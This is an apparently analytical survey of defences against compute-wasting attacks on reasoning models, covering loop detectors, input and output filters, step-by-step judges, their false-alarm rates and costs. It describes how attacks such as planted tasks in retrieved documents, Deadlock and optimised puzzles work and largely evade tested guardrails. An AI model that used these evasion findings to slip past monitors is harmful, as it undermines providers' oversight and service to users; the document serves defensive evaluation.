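A service can delete text only before releasing it. A chatbot that displays each token at once has already shown the user the repeated lines. An agent may have acted on them, for example by running the same command several times. A warning is most useful in these cases.

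### Cutting loops out of reasoning traces

Reasoning models can waste more tokens in a loop because their output caps are higher. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a loop detector for these models and measured what it saves. They tested it on small open models that learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

The detector is a linear classifier on the activations of the final layer. It runs only at the blank line that ends each paragraph of the reasoning trace, so it adds almost no computation. To train it, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 traces per model and looked for paragraphs nearly identical in meaning to an earlier one. They labelled everything from the start of the first run of such paragraphs as repetitive.

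When the classifier flags two paragraphs in a row, the software cuts the trace there, adds a short instruction and gives the model a fixed number of tokens to finish. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the seven-billion-parameter version scored 89.8% without the detector. Cutting the trace without letting the model finish reduced the score to 78.2%, and letting it finish brought the score back to about 90%.

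The savings depend heavily on how the software picks tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's average response fell from 12,974 tokens to 6,027 under greedy decoding, a reduction of 54%, and accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%. With random sampling at a temperature of 0.6, a setting close to what DeepSeek recommends, the average response fell from 6,201 tokens to 5,345, a reduction of 14%, with no change in accuracy. The result with random sampling is the better guide for a provider that follows the recommendation.

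Xie and colleagues argue that models rarely escape such loops on their own, but their data support this mainly for greedy decoding. On the MATH-500 problems, 90% of the paragraphs after the cutting point were repetitive under greedy decoding, compared with 22% under random sampling. With random sampling, the model often left the loop by itself, so some cuts removed useful reasoning. Accuracy on these problems still fell by less than half a percentage point, probably because the model could finish its answer after the cut.

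Some responses began to loop again after the cut. The fixed number of tokens limits what the provider pays for a second loop. A service could also repeat the procedure or force the model to answer immediately.

### Can a monitor predict that reasoning will fail?

Circular reasoning should give more warning than a verbatim loop, because the model restates the same doubt in new words before it starts to repeat itself exactly. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses this phase to predict loops of repeated sentences. Its detector averages the final layer's activations over each sentence and uses a linear classifier to turn the average into a score. It then subtracts the average score in responses that don't loop and adds up the differences with CUSUM, the running sum that Alshaalan and Rodrigues use for prompts. It raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several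 sentences in a row.

Across eight reasoning models, the detector warned before 64% to 76% of the loops. The average warning came about 1,300 to 1,870 tokens before the repetition started. But the detector also flagged 24% to 34% of the responses that didn't loop. Without the requirement for several sentences in a row, it would have flagged 40% to 62%.

Loops were far harder to predict than to recognise. On the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a linear classifier separated looping text from normal text with 99.8% accuracy, but the early detector for the same model caught 76% of the loops with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

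These false-alarm rates would be a serious problem in a live service. Duan and colleagues tested equal numbers of looping and normal responses, on arithmetic and logic tasks chosen because they cause loops. On a sample of graduate-level questions, the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell into sentence loops in 6% of responses. If the detector still caught 74% of that model's loops and wrongly flagged 24% of its normal responses, 1,000 responses would produce about 44 correct warnings and 226 false ones. Ordinary questions might cause fewer false alarms than the test tasks did, but the paper doesn't measure this.

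The results aren't comparable with those of the PREWARN tests, although the warnings also look much earlier. The detector for reasoning models had a false-alarm rate about five times as high, and a looser threshold makes alarms come earlier. The researchers also used greedy decoding and marked the start of the loop with a rule, without human checks.

In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tried to predict, almost from the start of the trace, which responses would never finish, whether or not they repeated themselves. These would include responses stuck in the endless corrections that Lazaridis and colleagues call doom looping, which text rules often miss.

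The researchers gave the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 200 problems from past AIME competitions, with greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. It failed to finish 43.5% of them. It answered 96.5% of the finished problems correctly but only 11.5% of the unfinished ones, so stopping the unfinished runs early would have lost few correct answers. The researchers estimated the possible saving at 43.5% of the computation, but that is the share of runs that didn't finish. Finished runs averaged only about 4,100 tokens, so the unfinished ones used about 65% of all tokens.

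The predictions were too weak to achieve that saving. Probes that used the activations after 50 to 300 tokens had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.62, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for a classifier based on repetition and entropy. With 200 problems, the difference could be due to chance. Oladri and colleagues also subtracted any AUROC below 0.5 from 1, so even a useless probe would tend to score slightly above 0.5. They conclude that the predictions are not accurate enough for production.

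### Who can use each method

The choice of method depends on how much of the model's output and internals the operator can access.

| Method | What it needs | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Text rules | The generated tokens | The company that runs the model, or a developer for the text the service returns |
| Confidence rules | The probability of each token | The company that runs the model, or a developer if the service returns probabilities |
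| Frozen probes and the detectors for reasoning models | Activations during generation, and training for each model | Whoever runs the model |
| Adapted probes | The same, plus a second pass through part of the model | Whoever runs the model |

If the service hides the reasoning trace, a developer can't apply even a text rule to it. The developer sees a loop as a long wait followed by no answer or a poor one, and depends on the provider to stop it.

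A company that runs an open model on its own servers can use any of these methods. De Negri and colleagues have published their probes for Apertus, Llama and Mistral, with thresholds for false-alarm limits of 1%, 5% and 10%. The frozen probes add very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

The adapted probes are not worth using if the only aim is to save computation. The one in the Apertus table needs a second pass through 31 of the model's 32 layers for every token of every response. Its median alarm comes 60 tokens earlier than the frozen probe's on the 3.2% of responses that loop, which saves about two tokens per response when averaged over all responses.

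## What does a filter gain by reading the prompt and the response together?

Suppose someone asks an application what year a museum opened, and the model generates a coherent reasoning trace of 15,000 tokens before it answers. An input filter has nothing to flag, because the question is ordinary. An output monitor finds no loop, and the trace's length alone doesn't indicate an attack, because some mathematics problems lead to traces just as long. A filter that reads both texts can flag the exchange as suspicious, because the question didn't need so much reasoning.

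A task planted in a retrieved document, as in the attack by Kumar and colleagues, would produce a mismatch between a simple question and a long response. But the mismatch doesn't prove an attack, since a model can also overthink a simple question by itself.

### What the response adds to the prompt

Liu and colleagues measure how far attacks differ from honest traffic by relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible exchange, divide its probability among attacks by its probability in honest traffic, and take the logarithm. Relative entropy is the average of these logarithms over the attacks. It is zero if attacks and honest traffic are distributed identically. The chain rule splits it into two parts:

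D(prompt and response) = D(prompt) + average of D(response given the prompt)

The left side is the shift in the whole exchange, and D(prompt) is the shift in the prompts alone. The last term compares the responses a prompt receives during attacks with those it receives in honest traffic, averaged over the attack prompts.

If a filter reads everything the model reads, the last term is zero, because the same model answers everyone. A gibberish prompt that makes the model loop would do so for anyone who sent it, so repetitive output doesn't shift this term, although Liu and colleagues give it as an example of such a shift.

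The last term matters when the filter reads less than the model does. In the museum example, the filter reads only the user's question, not the document with the planted task. The same question gets short responses when there is no attack and long ones when there is, so the response gives the filter information about the document it didn't read.

An invented example shows how much reading the prompt and response together can help. In an application's honest traffic, 90% of the questions are simple and 10% are hard. The model gives long responses to 1% of the simple questions and 90% of the hard ones. An attacker then plants tasks in the retrieved documents, and the model gives long responses to 90% of the questions of each kind.

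| Guardrail | Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Relative entropy of what it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | None that helps | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Output monitor | Flag long responses | 90% | 9.9% | 1.77 |
| Input-output filter | Flag long responses to simple questions | 81% | 0.9% | 3.44 |

With a million honest requests and a thousand attacks, the output monitor raises 99,000 false alarms and misses 100 attacks. The input-output filter raises 9,000 false alarms and misses 190 attacks. It misses more because it does not flag long responses to hard questions, which are equally common with and without the attack. This also prevents false alarms for honest users who ask hard questions.

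### Does a large shift guarantee detection?

Liu and colleagues argue that attacks with a large shift are easy to detect. They give two limits on the error of the best possible detector, where Δ is the relative entropy and half of the traffic consists of attacks:

error ≥ (1 − √(1 − e^(−Δ))) / 2

error ≤ e^(−Δ/2) / 2

The first limit is correct. At Δ = 0.1, even the best detector gets at least 34.6% of its decisions wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Any detector will therefore make errors when attacks closely resemble honest traffic.

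The second limit is wrong. Suppose honest users never send 1% of the attack prompts, and the other 99% match honest traffic exactly. The relative entropy is infinite, because the calculation divides by the probability that an honest user sends those 1%, which is zero. The formula therefore gives an error of zero. But a detector without false alarms can flag only the 1%, so it misses 99% of the attacks, and the lowest possible error is 49.5%.

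The limit also fails when the relative entropy is finite. If the unusual 1% is a single gibberish string of 500 tokens, with an average negative log-probability of 9 per token in honest traffic, the relative entropy is about 45. The formula then gives an error below one in ten billion, but the true minimum error is still about 49.5%.

Relative entropy is an average of logarithms, so a few extreme exchanges can dominate it. A valid upper limit on the error is B/2, where the overlap B is the sum of √(p × q) over all exchanges, and p and q are each exchange's honest and attack probabilities. Replacing B with e^(−Δ/2) can make the limit too low, because B is never smaller than that expression. In the example with the infinite shift, B is about 0.995 and the correct limit is 49.7%.

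This undermines the paper's conclusion that an attack must keep both prompts and responses close to normal to evade detection. The proof relies on the second limit. Perplexity filters still catch gibberish attacks when nearly every attack prompt is gibberish, but their success depends on how many attacks stand out rather than how strange the most extreme ones are.

Assuming that half of the traffic is attacks also hides the benefit of reading both texts. The input-output filter in the table misses more attacks than the output monitor but raises fewer false alarms. With equal numbers of attacks and honest requests, these differences cancel out, and both have an error of 9.95%. The input-output filter has a lower error only when honest requests outnumber attacks, as they normally do.

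### What existing language-model filters look for

Most input-output filters are language models trained to recognise harmful content. An influential early example is *Llama Guard*. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open Meta model, on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses, and kept the rest for testing.

Each request to Llama Guard has four parts:

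- a numbered list of forbidden categories, with descriptions
- an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's
- the conversation
- the required format of the verdict

The first token of the verdict is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. An operator can use the first token's probability as a score and set a threshold on it, as with perplexity.

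When Llama Guard classifies a response, it also reads the prompt. In an example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The response falls under criminal planning even though the question is harmless.

Llama Guard's six categories cover violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning, but not wasted computation. Inan and colleagues also trained the model to ignore anything outside its list. For some harmful examples, they removed the violated categories from the list and changed the correct verdict to "safe". A 15,000-token response to a simple question therefore counts as safe under Llama Guard's categories.

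An operator can add new categories to Llama Guard because the list of categories is part of its input. Inan and colleagues report success with new policies, either from descriptions alone or with two to four examples per category. They did not try a category for wasted computation, and the length of reasoning traces would be an obstacle. They trained Llama Guard on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a 15,000-token trace is far longer than anything in its training data, and the input would have no room for examples of such traces.

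Later filters differ in how and when they reach a verdict. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a filter to reason before giving its verdict, using about 127,000 examples with reasoning steps written by GPT-4o. Across 13 tests, the eight-billion-parameter version's average F1 score was about 21 points higher than Llama Guard 3's. The filter has no fixed list of harm categories, which should help it recognise new kinds of harm. But it classifies only whether the prompt and the response are each harmful and whether the model refused, so it doesn't address wasted computation either.

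Streaming filters classify a response while the model is still generating it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes one that adds a small classifier to label each new token. This streaming version of Qwen3Guard is somewhat less accurate than the version that reads whole responses. Both come in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

The Qwen Team trained the whole-response version on data that included reasoning traces and tested it on both traces and answers, so it could be a better starting point than Llama Guard for checking long reasoning. However, none of its nine categories, which include copyright violation and politically sensitive topics, covers excessive length, loops or irrelevant work.

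*NExT-Guard* (2026), which proposes a streaming filter that needs no token-by-token labels, compares Qwen3Guard with two other streaming filters, SCM and Kelp. The comparison counts a response as unsafe if a filter raises an alarm at any point. Longer responses give a filter more chances to raise a false alarm, so an operator should set the threshold using responses of similar length to those the filter will check.

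Liu and colleagues instructed their judges to look for wasted computation, but they used one judge for prompts and another for responses, so neither judge compared the two. They flagged an exchange if either judge flagged it.

### A monitor that compares each step with the question

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that does make this comparison. They call a reasoning trace safe if it is logically consistent, resists manipulation and is no longer than the question's complexity justifies. The museum trace fails the last requirement.

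The monitor runs alongside the reasoning model and treats each blank line in the trace as the end of a step. After every step, it sends the question, any background text, all the earlier steps and the new step to a general language model. The instructions list nine types of error:

| Stage | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Understanding the question | Misinterpretation, missing constraints, wrong translation into symbols |
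| Carrying out the reasoning | Logical fallacy, calculation error, inconsistency |
| Managing the process | Reasoning loop, goal deviation, premature conclusion |

The language model returns a yes-or-no verdict, the type of error, a confidence score, a quote of the faulty text and a short explanation. If it finds an error, the monitor stops the generation. The language model is instructed to judge only the newest step and not to treat guesses or questions as errors, because a model exploring a problem naturally produces both.

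Human annotators labelled 4,155 faulty traces to check the list of errors. In 200 traces from the planted-task attack, 74.5% of the errors were misinterpretations and 25% were goal deviations. A judge can recognise either type only by comparing the reasoning with the question, so these results are good evidence for reading both texts. Traces from Deadlock, an attack that locks a model into repeating itself, contained mostly reasoning loops (69.6%), which an output monitor could find without the question.

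Wang and colleagues also conclude that process errors are strong signs of manipulation, because they made up at most 1.7% of the errors in ordinary solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, a mathematics test. That conclusion is too strong, because Lazaridis, De Negri, Duan and their colleagues all found loops without any attack, and loops were common in some models and tasks. A service therefore has good reason to stop a response that loops, but the loop is weak evidence that the user intended an attack.

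#### Accuracy

The main test used 450 faulty traces, apparently 50 for each type of error. The monitor scored a success only if it identified the first faulty step. The table shows its success rates with four language models. The figures in brackets are for a version without the list of error types.

| Model behind the monitor | All nine types | Reasoning loops | Goal deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
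| Gemini-3-Flash | 87% (63%) | 94% (2%) | 98% (30%) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 84% (79%) | 98% (90%) | 92% (86%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 84% (67%) | 88% (60%) | 90% (34%) |
| GPT-4o | 69% (66%) | 62% (60%) | 94% (86%) |

Gemini-3-Flash located 2% of the loops without the list and 94% with it. A capable model told only to find errors in general may not treat repetition as one. An operator who wants a judge to detect wasted computation should therefore ask for that explicitly and describe what it looks like.

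The success rates may understate how much computation the monitor can save. An alarm a few steps after the first faulty step counts as a failure in this test, although it would still prevent most of a long runaway trace. The rates can also make a bad detector look good. A checker for factual errors, built on GPT-4o, located 98% of the loops, but it also flagged 84% of correct traces. It probably located so many loops because many of those traces went wrong at the first step.

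#### False alarms

With Gemini-3-Flash, the monitor flagged two of 193 correct traces (1.04%). With so few alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 4%. The traces came from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions that Qwen and Llama models wrote for mathematics problems.

As with windowed perplexity, the false-alarm rate could be much higher on long texts, because the monitor checks the trace after every step. If false alarms are independent and each correct step has a 0.1% chance of triggering one, a trace of 200 correct steps has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

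A larger problem is that the monitor stops at the first error of any type, even in an honest trace, and reasoning models often make a mistake and correct it later. The test of false alarms used only traces without errors, so it didn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt a model that was about to correct itself.

Because the monitor reports the type of each error, a provider that only wants to save computation could stop responses for loops and goal deviations and ignore calculation errors. It would also have to decide what to do about misinterpretation, which was the most common error in the planted-task traces but also made up 13% of the errors in the honest Omni-MATH solutions.

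#### Savings under attack

Wang and colleagues ran the monitor against live attacks on 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. They measured token amplification, which is the number of reasoning tokens under attack divided by the number for the same question without an attack. This differs from the amplification ratio, which divides by prompt length. The table gives the averages for two small open reasoning models.

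| Model under attack | Attack | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Planted tasks | 3.39 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Deadlock | 33.86 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Planted tasks | 29.74 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Deadlock | 16.85 | 4.69 |

In these tests, the monitor used GPT-4o, the weakest of the four models at locating errors, and still removed most of the waste. However, the false-alarm rate comes from the version that used Gemini-3-Flash, so no version has both a measured saving and a measured false-alarm rate.

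The monitor also shortened attacks. Under Deadlock, the DeepSeek model ran for more than 428 seconds without the monitor and less than 4 seconds with it. BadChain is an attack that aims for a wrong answer and doesn't make the response much longer. Under BadChain, the response took 1.04 times as long as normal. The paper gives no times for honest requests, which make up most of a service's traffic.

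One failure came from dividing the trace into steps at blank lines. Phi-4-mini-reasoning fell into a loop that contained no blank lines, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step. The monitor detected the loop but quoted so much of it that it reached its own output limit. The response took 41.92 seconds without the monitor and 50.06 seconds with it. Ending a step after a fixed number of tokens, even without a blank line, would prevent this.

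The tests did not include fluent puzzles. A long, coherent attempt to solve a hard puzzle may stay on the question without looping, so it may not match any of the nine error types. The museum trace could also be missed if the model uses its 15,000 tokens to check the date in different ways. The definition of safe reasoning rules out disproportionate length, but none of the error types covers it.

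### Does a stopped request still get an answer?

Wang and colleagues don't report whether a user receives an answer after the monitor stops a trace. Three of the four averages with the monitor are below 1, so the model stopped, on average, before it would have finished normal reasoning. Where the average was 0.11, the model had generated about a ninth of the usual tokens, and most users probably got no useful answer unless the service did something more.

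The tests on wrong-answer attacks have the same gap, because a request that ends without an answer also counts as a failed attack. On DeepSeek-V3.2, BadChain produced the wrong answer in 78% of attempts without the monitor and in none with it.

An attacker who typed the prompt doesn't need an answer. But when the attacker planted the task, the user asked an honest question, and a guardrail that stops the response without replacing it makes the service useless to that user. The guardrail then lets the attacker deny service with less effort than before.

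The best recovery depends on the type of error. For a loop, the service can cut off the repetition and let the model finish within a fixed number of tokens, as Xie and colleagues did. That works less well for a planted task, because much of the trace may be about the wrong problem. The service could instead discard the trace and rerun the question without the suspect document.

Running the question again takes fewer tokens than letting the attack continue. Suppose the monitor stops every attacked request and the second run uses the normal number of tokens. With planted tasks, the total number of tokens is then 1.67 times normal on the DeepSeek model, compared with 3.39 times without the monitor. On Phi-4-mini-reasoning, it is 1.26 times normal instead of 29.74. Wang and colleagues mention returning to an earlier point in the trace as a possible response to an alarm, but they tested only stopping.

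The second run may lack information the user needs, since the suspect document could also contain the answer. An application could replace the document with another source or tell the user that it left the document out.

### What a judge costs

A judge that reads each exchange once, at the end, is fairly cheap. The cost of a judge that reads along depends on how often it rereads the text. If a trace has n steps of s tokens each, a judge that rereads everything after each step processes

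s × n × (n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. For 150 steps of 100 tokens, that is about 1.13 million tokens to check a trace of 15,000.

The server can avoid most of this by storing its intermediate results for text it has already processed, as it does during normal generation. This works for the monitor because its input starts with the instructions and keeps the earlier steps in the same order. The table compares the arithmetic for judging a 15,000-token trace from a model with 32 billion parameters, assuming two operations per parameter per token and 50 tokens for each step's verdict.

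| Judge | How it reads the trace | Cost relative to generating the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Once, at the end | About 22% |
| 7 billion parameters | Everything again after each step | About 17 times |
| 7 billion parameters | After each step, with stored results | About 33% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, streaming | Each token once | About 2% |

These rough estimates leave out the judge's instructions, and they overstate the compute needed for reading because processors handle existing text more efficiently than they generate new text. Even so, the difference between the second and third rows is large enough to determine whether the monitor is affordable. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a large judge uses substantial resources and suggest training a smaller one for the task.

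A service can further reduce the judge's compute use by calling it only for long responses. If the service waits until a trace reaches 4,000 tokens, the judge never runs for most simple questions. Stopping a 15,000-token trace at that point would still save 11,000 tokens, or 73% of its length. The judge should still read the start of the trace, because the reasoning may have strayed from the question there.

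*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can also make a judge run too long if it reasons at length. Such a judge needs its own output cap and a rule for whether a request proceeds when the cap cuts off the verdict.

### When the trace is hidden

A step-by-step monitor needs the raw reasoning trace as the model generates it. A company that keeps its traces secret has to run the judge itself or trust another provider with the traces, which rules out some of the strongest judges.

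A developer who receives only the final answer can't use such a monitor. Comparing the question with the answer doesn't reveal a planted task either, because the answer is usually correct.

The number of reasoning tokens can partly replace the missing text. Liu and colleagues used the token counts that commercial providers reported to measure attacks on those providers' models. A developer who receives such counts can compare them with the difficulty of the question and flag a simple question that took 15,000 tokens, as in the invented example. A small classifier that sorts questions by difficulty would be enough for this, without reading the response.

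The reasoning-token count arrives after the provider has done the work, so this check can't save tokens on the first request, but it can prevent repeats. If many simple questions suddenly take thousands of reasoning tokens and the application retrieved the same page for all of them, the developer can remove that page from its sources without blocking the users who asked.

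## How do the three kinds of guardrail perform against the same attacks?

Liu and colleagues ran an input filter and an output monitor against the same five attacks. The input filter caught every prompt from two of the attacks, but at most 10% of the prompts from any of the other three. The output monitor caught at most 13.3% for any attack. Liu and colleagues did not test the third kind of guardrail, a filter that reads the prompt and the response together.

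The guardrails tested by Liu and colleagues flagged 10% of planted tasks. The step-by-step monitor by Wang and colleagues, which reads both the question and the reasoning and compares them, cut the reasoning on planted tasks to below its normal length. This suggests that reading both texts helps, but the comparison is rough because the tests used different models and one measured detection while the other measured reasoning length.

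### How the test worked

All the attacks targeted Qwen3-32B. For the input guardrail, Liu and colleagues used a perplexity filter and an LLM judge, and flagged a prompt if either one did. The filter measured perplexity with GPT-2, and its threshold was the highest perplexity of any SimpleQA question. The judge, GPT-4o, classified each prompt as normal or malicious.

The output monitor used GPT-4o to classify the first 2,000 tokens of each response. Liu and colleagues stopped there because a monitor that waits for the whole response can't cut it short. The combined guardrail flagged an exchange if either the input filter or the output monitor flagged it.

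One of the attacks, CatAttack, adds a short, irrelevant passage to an ordinary question. The test also included LLM-Gen and LRM-Gen, two sets of puzzles that Liu and colleagues had not optimised.

| Prompts | Average tokens generated | Flagged at the input | Flagged at the output | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA questions (honest) | 1,394 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME problems (honest) | 12,662 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
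| Engorgio | 199 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| AutoDoS | 5,477 | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Planted tasks | 2,556 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| CatAttack | 5,034 | 2.7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Unoptimised puzzles (LLM-Gen) | 14,470 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Unoptimised puzzles (LRM-Gen) | 12,369 | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimised puzzles (ReasoningBomb) | 19,698 | 0.2% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The ReasoningBomb row covers only the version with the longest prompts, which averaged 375 tokens. The paper's abstract gives an amplification ratio of 286.7 alongside the 98.4% of attacks that escaped detection, but the ratio comes from the version with 60-token prompts, whose detection rate could be higher or lower.

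### The guardrails mostly caught cheap attacks

Blocking Engorgio saved almost no tokens because its prompts led to short responses. AutoDoS, planted tasks and CatAttack led to longer responses, but all three produced fewer than half as many tokens as the ordinary AIME problems. Only the puzzles produced as many tokens as the AIME problems or more, and the guardrails missed nearly all of the puzzles.

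A provider that cares about computation should therefore weight detection rates by the number of tokens generated. If a service received equal numbers of prompts from the five attacks, the combined guardrail would flag about 43% of them. Assuming flagged responses have the average length for their attack, those prompts would account for only about 19% of the tokens generated, and nearly all of those tokens would come from AutoDoS.

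The unoptimised puzzles escaped detection about as often as the optimised ones, so optimisation does little to explain the low detection rate. Puzzles are ordinary requests for a reasoning model, and optimisation mainly made the responses longer.

### Which check caught AutoDoS?

Liu and colleagues report only the combined result for the perplexity filter and the input judge, so it's unclear which of them flagged AutoDoS. The 100% detection rate is hard to reconcile with the fact that the prompts are readable and the same paper classifies the attack as stealthy.

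The judge is the more likely explanation. The filter's threshold came from questions averaging about 32 tokens, and GPT-2 has little context for predicting words in such short texts. Long, fluent text usually has lower perplexity, so it should pass a threshold set this way. GPT-2 also can't process more than 1,024 tokens at once, and the AutoDoS prompts averaged 5,215. The paper doesn't explain how the filter handled prompts over this limit.

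The judge may have caught Engorgio too, because its instructions list gibberish as a sign of an attack. A provider choosing between a cheap perplexity filter and a more expensive judge therefore can't tell from this test how much each contributes.

The output judge missed most AutoDoS responses, probably because most of their tokens were in the answer. On average, only 812 of the 5,477 tokens were in the reasoning trace. The judge's instructions described circular or repetitive reasoning, which doesn't match a long but orderly answer. *Crabs* (2024), which introduced AutoDoS, also tested output monitoring by having a model judge its own responses, and the model rated most of them harmless.

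### Why the judges missed the puzzles

The input judge is instructed to class a prompt as malicious if it contains gibberish, endless loops or impossible requirements, and to class puzzles, mathematics problems and complex reasoning tasks as normal. Without the second rule, it might have flagged the AIME problems.

However, the judge may have to try to solve a puzzle to recognise that it is impossible, and an input filter is supposed to avoid that work. In one example from the paper, DeepSeek's chat model reasoned for more than thirteen minutes before concluding that a puzzle had no solution.

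Checking whether a puzzle is solvable wouldn't be enough. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *SMTrap* that valid puzzles with a single solution also cause very long reasoning, including in newer models such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their remedy uses tools rather than detection, and it reduced token use by 90% on average.

The output judge had too little text to work with. It read only 2,000 tokens, about a tenth of the average response to an optimised puzzle, and an attempt that later fails can still look productive at that point.

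The judge flagged 6 of these 450 responses to attack prompts (1.3%) and 1 of the 90 responses to AIME problems (1.1%). Each of the 150 attack prompts and 30 AIME problems was run three times. The test therefore gives no evidence that the judge could distinguish attack prompts from ordinary math problems.

An alarm at 2,000 tokens would save about 90% of an average puzzle response, but the judge raised so few alarms that the average saving was only about 240 tokens per attack, or 1.2%. A monitor could check again at 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, when a lack of progress may be easier to see, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

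The input judge's verdicts also seem to have varied by chance. Its 0.2% detection rate corresponds to one flag in 450 runs. A perplexity filter always gives the same result for the same prompt, so the flag must have come from the judge, which apparently accepted that prompt in the other two runs.

#### Would another threshold or judge do better?

Each judge also returned a confidence score between 0 and 1, but the published rates use only the verdicts. Detection rates can depend heavily on the score threshold. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested small, fast models as guardrails against other attacks, such as attempts to extract secrets. One model with 0.8 billion parameters detected only 9.6% of the attacks at a threshold of 0.5. But its AUROC was 0.933, which means it usually scored attacks higher than honest prompts, so a lower threshold would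 have caught many more.

The same might be true of GPT-4o's confidence scores, although its similar results on puzzles and AIME problems aren't encouraging. A newer judge might also do better, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3-32B from 2025. No one appears to have published a repeat of the test with 2026 models. The researchers who ran the test also designed the ReasoningBomb attack, so they had little reason to look for the strongest possible guardrail. An independent test with several judges and thresholds would be better evidence of what guardrails can achieve.

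### How much do zero false alarms prove?

The input filters flagged none of the 100 SimpleQA questions and none of the 30 AIME problems. The perplexity filter could not have flagged any SimpleQA question, because its threshold was the highest perplexity among those questions, so only the AIME problems tested it for false alarms.

Zero false alarms in a small sample can still hide a substantial false-alarm rate. With n honest prompts and no alarms, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval is

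1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 30 prompts, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 11.6%. The judge was tested on all 130 prompts, so its upper limit is 2.8%, or 28,000 false alarms per million honest requests. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports the same kind of interval for its larger models, which raised no false alarms on 125 harmless prompts but could still have had a true rate as high as 2.9%.

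A provider would need to test about 3,700 honest prompts with no false alarms to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The prompts would also have to resemble the provider's own traffic, including any source code, error logs or text in other languages.

### What if attacks are rare?

When attacks are rare, most flags can be wrong even at a low false-alarm rate, as the earlier example with a thousand attacks a day showed. Let a be the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is

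a × d / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

If 1,000 of a million requests are attacks and the guardrail detects 98% of the attacks, it flags 980 of them. The false-alarm rate determines how many legitimate requests it also flags.

| False-alarm rate | Honest requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 8.9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49.5% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 91% |

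At a false-alarm rate of 1%, perfect detection would add 20 correct flags, raising the share of flags that are correct only from 8.9% to 9.1%. When attacks are this rare, a provider gains much more from reducing false alarms than from improving detection.

The combined guardrail does far worse against fluent puzzles, according to the rates Liu and colleagues measured. Suppose the 1,000 attacks are optimised puzzles, and that a tenth of the honest requests resemble AIME problems and the rest resemble SimpleQA questions. The guardrail would flag about 16 attacks and 1,110 honest requests, so only about one flag in 70 would be correct.

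Flags become more reliable during a large attack. If 10% of a million requests are attacks, a guardrail with 98% detection and 1% false alarms flags 98,000 attacks and 9,000 honest requests, so about 92% of its flags are correct. It also flags 10.7% of all requests, up from 1.1%. The provider can see that increase without knowing which flags are correct, and could apply stricter measures until the rate falls.

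Repeated flags on one account are also stronger evidence than a single flag. If each honest request has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, only about one honest account in 9,000 would receive three or more flags in ten requests. In practice, false alarms cluster. For example, a programmer who pastes in error logs may trigger the filter every time. The provider should therefore check whether the flagged requests share an innocent feature before it restricts the account.

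Counting flags doesn't help if the guardrail rarely detects the attack. At a detection rate of 1.6%, an attacker who sends ten puzzles has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of being flagged three times, again assuming each detection is independent.

### What happens when a provider joins filters?

If one flag is enough to stop a request, each additional filter can add false alarms. The joint rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of all the rates. If the filters make their mistakes independently, it is

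1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₖ)

where f₁ to fₖ are the individual false-alarm rates.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, provides realistic rates for this calculation. On one set of harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate was 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for Prompt Guard, 1.6% for the paper's own system and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service. A combined system that flags a prompt whenever any of the four does would have a rate of 4.4% if their mistakes were independent, and between 2.2% and 4.5% however their mistakes overlap. At 4.4%, a million harmless prompts would produce 44,000 false alarms, twice as many as the moderation service alone.

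A provider with two filters could keep the joint false-positive rate at 1% by allowing each filter about 0.5%. Each filter would then need a stricter threshold, so it would catch fewer attacks than it would alone. A second filter is therefore worthwhile only if it catches enough attacks that the first one misses.

In the test by Liu and colleagues, the output judge added little. On AutoDoS and planted tasks, it flagged only exchanges that the input side had already caught. It raised the detection rate by about 1.3 percentage points for the optimised puzzles and by less for the unoptimised ones. It also produced the only false alarm.

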